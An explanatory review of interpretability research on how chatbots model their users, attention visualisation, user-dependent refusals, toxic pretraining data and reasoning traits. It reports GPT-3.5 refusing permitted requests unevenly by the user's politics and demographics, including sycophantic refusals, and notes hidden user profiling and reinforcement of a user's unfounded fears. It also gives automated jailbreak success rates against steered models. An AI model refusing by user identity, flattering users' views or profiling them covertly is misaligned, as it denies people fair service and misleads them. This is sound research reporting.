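Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 interpretability workshop at the Berkman Klein Center raised further objections. They said that some probes might reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple display could obscure a complicated system. Others worried that malicious actors could use dashboards to cause harm. The participants proposed that researchers use real conversations as well as synthetic ones, that users get access to the traits inferred about them, and that governments give companies reasons to open their models.

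Commercial use makes the second proposal somewhat urgent. Weaver quotes the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who imagined an AI car salesman that chats with a buyer and accurately works out how much the buyer is ready to spend. Companies could build such a profile without showing it to anyone. Wattenberg does not think the solution is for chatbots to have no view of their users. In the centre's February 2026 summary of Weaver's article, he points out that nobody expects another human to enter a conversation as a "tabula rasa", and suggests treating AI the same way.

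### User models in newer chatbots

Later researchers have looked for user models in other chatbots, often with better-controlled data. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) objected that Chen's simulated users revealed their traits mostly through stereotypes, so it was impossible to tell how much of the user model was stereotype. They instead wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. The user stated a trait in some and in others only mentioned a food, drink, hobby or character trait associated with a group. They trained their probes only on the introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and included a "no information" category, which TalkTuner's training data lacked.

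Their results support the basic finding in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and show that stereotypes readily shape how the models represent the user. The probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Even when users stated their gender, the probe on Llama got it wrong in up to 38.6% of cases if they then discussed interests associated with another gender.

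Users could not have discovered this by asking, because the chatbots named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions about the user's traits. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a decoder trained on activations revealed more about the chatbot's model of the user than direct questions did. Their decoder also predicted how the chatbot would behave after edits to its internals. They were interested in more than demographics. For instance, a chatbot might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears.

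*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an attempt to trace such inferences to individual neurons. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights, and the model must then fill in the user's gender, occupation and religion in a Wikipedia-style information box. This makes the model state its inference, so the researchers can work backwards from the answer to the neurons behind it. They call the set-up contrived and leave most of the circuit for future work.

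Real conversations reveal much less about the user than any of these test sets. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Gemma and Llama as the models processed conversations with real people. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than random guessing and better than always choosing the most common category, but the result was far weaker than the 0.94 to 0.98 on Chen's synthetic data. The paper also asked another chatbot, Kimi, to identify the users. Kimi scored 50.5 out of 100 on age, slightly below the 52.8 for always naming the most common group, and 58.6 on gender, against 49.8 for the same baseline. A dashboard for the general public would have to work with conversations like these, so many of its readings might be little better than guesses.

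Yan, Wu and Le (2026) provide the best causal evidence since TalkTuner in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one without. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Across five models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families, the hints significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations in every model, while hints that the user was white had no significant effect in any of them.

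Yan and colleagues then measured how far the hints had moved the activations. In the conditions with strong effects, larger movements usually went with larger changes in the films (correlation up to 0.87). This goes beyond Chen's steering experiments in that the conversation shifted the activations, as it would for a real user, whereas Chen's team changed them directly.

Both later groups also tested whether a user could correct or switch off the user model. Neplenbroek and colleagues used Chen's steering method to move the language models back towards the identity that users had stated, and the models then rated that identity the most likely in more than 77% of conversations. Steering towards "no information" failed, as answers to indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before.

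Yan and colleagues had more success by removing the part of the activations along a hint's direction. This often reduced the hint's influence more than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. It also largely preserved the models' general abilities. But TalkTuner's separate controls treat the traits as independent, and they were not. When a conversation hinted at two traits, the recommendations changed 28 to 38% less than the sum of the two separate changes. Whether the group could remove one trait's influence without disturbing the other's depended heavily on the model and the trait.

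## Joint work on attention, refusals and training data

Chen contributed part of the work on three other Harvard papers, each led by a colleague. Chen was first author on a fourth paper, about reasoning models, which came out of an internship at Meta.

### A map of attention

Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention to move information between parts of their input. In the sentence "The brown capybara is sleeping now", a model will probably move much more information between "capybara" and "is" than between "brown" and "now". Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern. Earlier tools mostly drew these patterns for one sentence or image at a time, which made it hard to tell a head's regular behaviour from a quirk of the example.

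Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, found a way to show many inputs at once. For every word, a head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The attention from word i to word j depends on the dot product of i's query and j's key, that is, the sum of their products number by number:

attention(i → j) = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists, which is 64 in the models the team studied. The sum runs over all the words in the input. The team plotted the queries and keys from hundreds of sentences as points in one shared space, so that a query would lie close to the keys that receive most of its attention.

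A large dot product doesn't always mean a short distance, so the team first made two adjustments that leave attention unchanged. One was to add the same vector to every key, which let them move the keys to overlap with the queries. If a query is (1, 2) and the two keys are (3, 0) and (0, 2), the dot products are 3 and 4, and the keys receive 27% and 73% of the attention, ignoring the division by √d. Adding (−1, 1) to both keys raises the dot products to 4 and 5, but the shares stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the dot products. The other adjustment was to multiply every query by some number and divide every key by it. After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 for the language model BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match. For two vision transformers it was −0.87 and −0.88.

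Chen names the vision transformers as the main contribution to the project. These models cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Given artificial images of colour and brightness gradients, one attention head grouped colourful patches by hue and another arranged grey ones by brightness. A third head sorted striped patches by the spacing and angle of their stripes. The team found four heads in the first two layers that linked patches to their neighbours on the left, on the right, above and below. Similar heads in the next two layers linked patches along a whole row or column.

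The plots also revealed a head in which every patch attended only to itself. The team checked the model's weights and found that the head computes queries and keys in almost the same way (correlation 0.94). The weights are firmer evidence than a pattern in a scatterplot, because flattening 64 dimensions into two or three distorts some distances. One researcher the team interviewed liked the shapes but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The gradient images contain little except colour and brightness, so they can't show what the same heads do with a photograph.

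AttentionViz is a tool for forming hypotheses. Its plots leave out the value vectors, which carry the information an attention head moves. The team also did not switch heads off to see whether the model's output changed.

### Refusals that depend on the user

TalkTuner's users had noticed that the chatbot's answers varied with how it modeled them. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) asked whether the information a chatbot has about a user also affects whether it answers at all. Chen ran early experiments and made many of the observations that shaped the project, then took a smaller role. Victoria Li designed and ran most of the final experiments, with some support from Chen, who also made the final versions of some charts.

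The team tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in June 2024. Each conversation opened with a short biography, such as that of a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, five for each group. The groups covered political views, gender, four ethnicities, three age ranges and fans of every team in the National Football League (NFL). Some requests were for information that OpenAI's rules restrict, such as how to cheat on a test. Others called for drastic left-wing or right-wing policies. The team sent more than 225,000 requests in all.

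GPT-4o judged whether each response answered the request. It counted both "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and a lecture on the value of studying as refusals. Counting only stock phrases would have missed many refusals, because the model being tested used fewer such phrases whenever a user had introduced themselves.

Users' politics had by far the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused right-wing requests 76% of the time for liberals and 44% for conservatives, and left-wing requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. When asked for a policy to arm all teachers and school staff, it refused liberals in 37 of 50 attempts and conservatives in none. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with a user's views. Political views made no significant difference to refusals of requests for restricted information.

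The demographic gaps on restricted information were smaller. The team's analysis of variance implies that the model refused women about 3 percentage points more often than men, and Asian Americans 9 to 14 points more often than the other three ethnic groups. The same calculation reproduces the political gaps above. Users aged 55 to 64 received the fewest refusals, about 6 points below teenagers and 8 below people aged 35 to 44. The finding that ChatGPT refuses younger users more often is therefore due to the low refusal rate in the oldest group.

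The results on age, gender and ethnicity, which come first in Chen's summary of the paper, are less secure than the political ones. When the team compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly, but refusals of political requests did not. With only five biographies per group, a gap of 3 points between women and men could easily come from the particular people GPT-3.5 invented. The biographies also differed in more than the intended trait, since only the women's mentioned gender explicitly.

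The team then asked whether the model was guessing users' politics from other details. They compared the refusals for each biography with those for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

guardrail conservatism = ρ(r, r̄_C) − ρ(r, r̄_L)

In this formula, r is the list of refusal rates for one biography across all the requests, r̄_C and r̄_L are the average lists for conservatives and liberals, and ρ is the correlation between two lists. A higher score means the model treated the user more like a conservative. The scores rose with age and were higher for men than for women. Among the ethnic groups, they were highest for white users and lowest for Black users, which roughly matches American voting patterns. The one Cuban American biography scored −0.05, while the other Hispanic ones scored between −0.21 and −0.28. Cuban Americans lean more Republican than other Hispanic voters, but a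 single biography is weak evidence that the model has learned this pattern.

The pattern was similar for football fans. Across NFL teams, the score correlated at 0.42 with the politics of the team's real fans, so fans' politics accounts for about 18% of the variation between teams. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often in all three categories. It refused them 5% more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans on restricted information, 7% more often on right-wing requests and 10% more often on left-wing ones. If the categories were independent, chance alone would be unlikely to give the same team the most refusals in all three.

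All of this evidence is behavioural. The team had no access to GPT-3.5's activations, so they could not check whether a user model caused the gaps, or even whether a refusal came from the language model or a separate filter.

The results also come from a model now several generations old. Li and colleagues warned that the effects might not hold in later versions of ChatGPT, and that users don't usually give a biography before asking a question.

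### Toxic text in the training data

Developers usually remove abusive text from the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether this makes it harder to stop the model from producing such text later. Li led the project. Chen is the second of four authors, and the other two are Viégas and Wattenberg. The paper does not list each author's contributions.

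Their reasoning starts from superposition, the idea that a network with more features than dimensions must let the features' directions overlap. The team defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, a push of 1 unit against it also moves some other feature by 0.8, which may make the text worse in ways unrelated to toxicity. With an entanglement of 0.1, the same push would do much less damage.

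They first tested the idea on a tiny transformer that had to learn 12 features in four dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the average entanglement can't fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. The team made some features rare in the training data and then gradually added examples of them. The rare features' entanglement started well above that of the common features and fell towards it, to about 0.8.

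The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The team trained versions of it from scratch on C4, a collection of filtered web text, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan in shares of 0 to 25%. Every version had the same amount of C4, so having less clean text could not explain any harm. The team trained each version twice.

The team then used linear probes on the attention heads to tell toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none. The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which is the more useful difference because those are the heads a developer would edit. Unlike the experiment with the tiny transformer, this one didn't measure entanglement directly. A probe can become more accurate while the direction it finds still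 overlaps with others, so the link between the two experiments is plausible but indirect.

The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was steering the activations, much as in TalkTuner, at the 30 heads where probes worked best. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen dataset were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how badly each model predicted ordinary web text.

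| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction loss, clean data | Prediction loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was the more toxic of the two without treatment, but the less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering reduced its toxicity to 2.6 but made its predictions considerably worse, so the fairest comparison is between settings that harm predictions by similar amounts. Weak steering of the 4chan model left less toxicity than strong steering of the clean one (16.3 against 19.8) and harmed predictions far less. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, where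 weak steering of the 4chan model did about as well as medium steering of the clean model, with slightly less harm to predictions.

When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the clean model. With DPO, the lowest ToxiGen score came at 15%. Li and colleagues tested a 25% share only to make sure they had passed the best point, and they advise against using that much. They regard 10% as specific to their small models and tell developers to find their own figure by experiment.

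The team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference of 15 attacks in 200 that could be due to chance. Without steering, more than three quarters succeeded against both. A company that controls its own chatbot can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off and have the more toxic model.

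### How reasoning models differ

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They asked whether different models reason differently, and whether those differences help explain why some models do better. Earlier studies had mostly counted types of reasoning that researchers chose in advance. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, propose the types.

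In their method, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), Llama compares two models' reasoning on the same question and describes how they differ, for example that one keeps re-checking the same fact. It then marks where these traits occur in other reasoning texts, and a logistic classifier learns from the marks to predict which model wrote each text. When the classifier gets one wrong, Llama proposes further traits based on that example. The cycle stops after 20 rounds without a new trait, or when it reaches a limit on the number of examples. The team gave the models code names such as "Omelet" so that Llama could not rely on prior information about them.

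They applied LOT to 24,444 reasoning texts from 12 open models on science, mathematics and programming questions. LOT could tell the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest with 80 to 93% accuracy, but was less accurate when the models were closer in size. The smaller models more often repeated the same reasoning or switched between theories. Seed-Coder, whose developers had trained its reasoning only on programming, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the mathematics problems. Phi-4 repeatedly checked the format of its answer, probably because a training program could only reward answers it could read.

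High accuracy alone would not show that the models reason differently. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already identified which of five models wrote a text 97.1% of the time, and wording may be enough for that. LOT's advantage is that people can read the traits and judge whether they concern reasoning or style. The list of traits also seems fairly stable, as Chen, Mao and colleagues report on the project page *Their thoughts tell who they are* that 11 of 17 themes appeared in at least four of five runs.

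The ICLR conference lists a 2026 paper, *Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM*, with the same method, number of models and results, so it is evidently a later version. ICLR also published *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which likewise builds its categories from the models' own reasoning.

The team first found which reasoning traits were associated with correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then tested these traits by intervention, as in Chen's earlier work, but edited text instead of activations. Most of the models couldn't follow an instruction to begin their reasoning with a given sentence, so the team couldn't simply tell them to reason differently. Instead, it had the smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own reasoning, add or remove steps in the summary, expand it again and answer from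 the result.

This raised accuracy by 3.3 to 5.7% for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, got worse, apparently because summarising alone did so much harm. For all four, the edited summaries gave better results than unedited ones put through the same process, so the edits themselves helped. But the team chose and tested the edits on GPQA, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.
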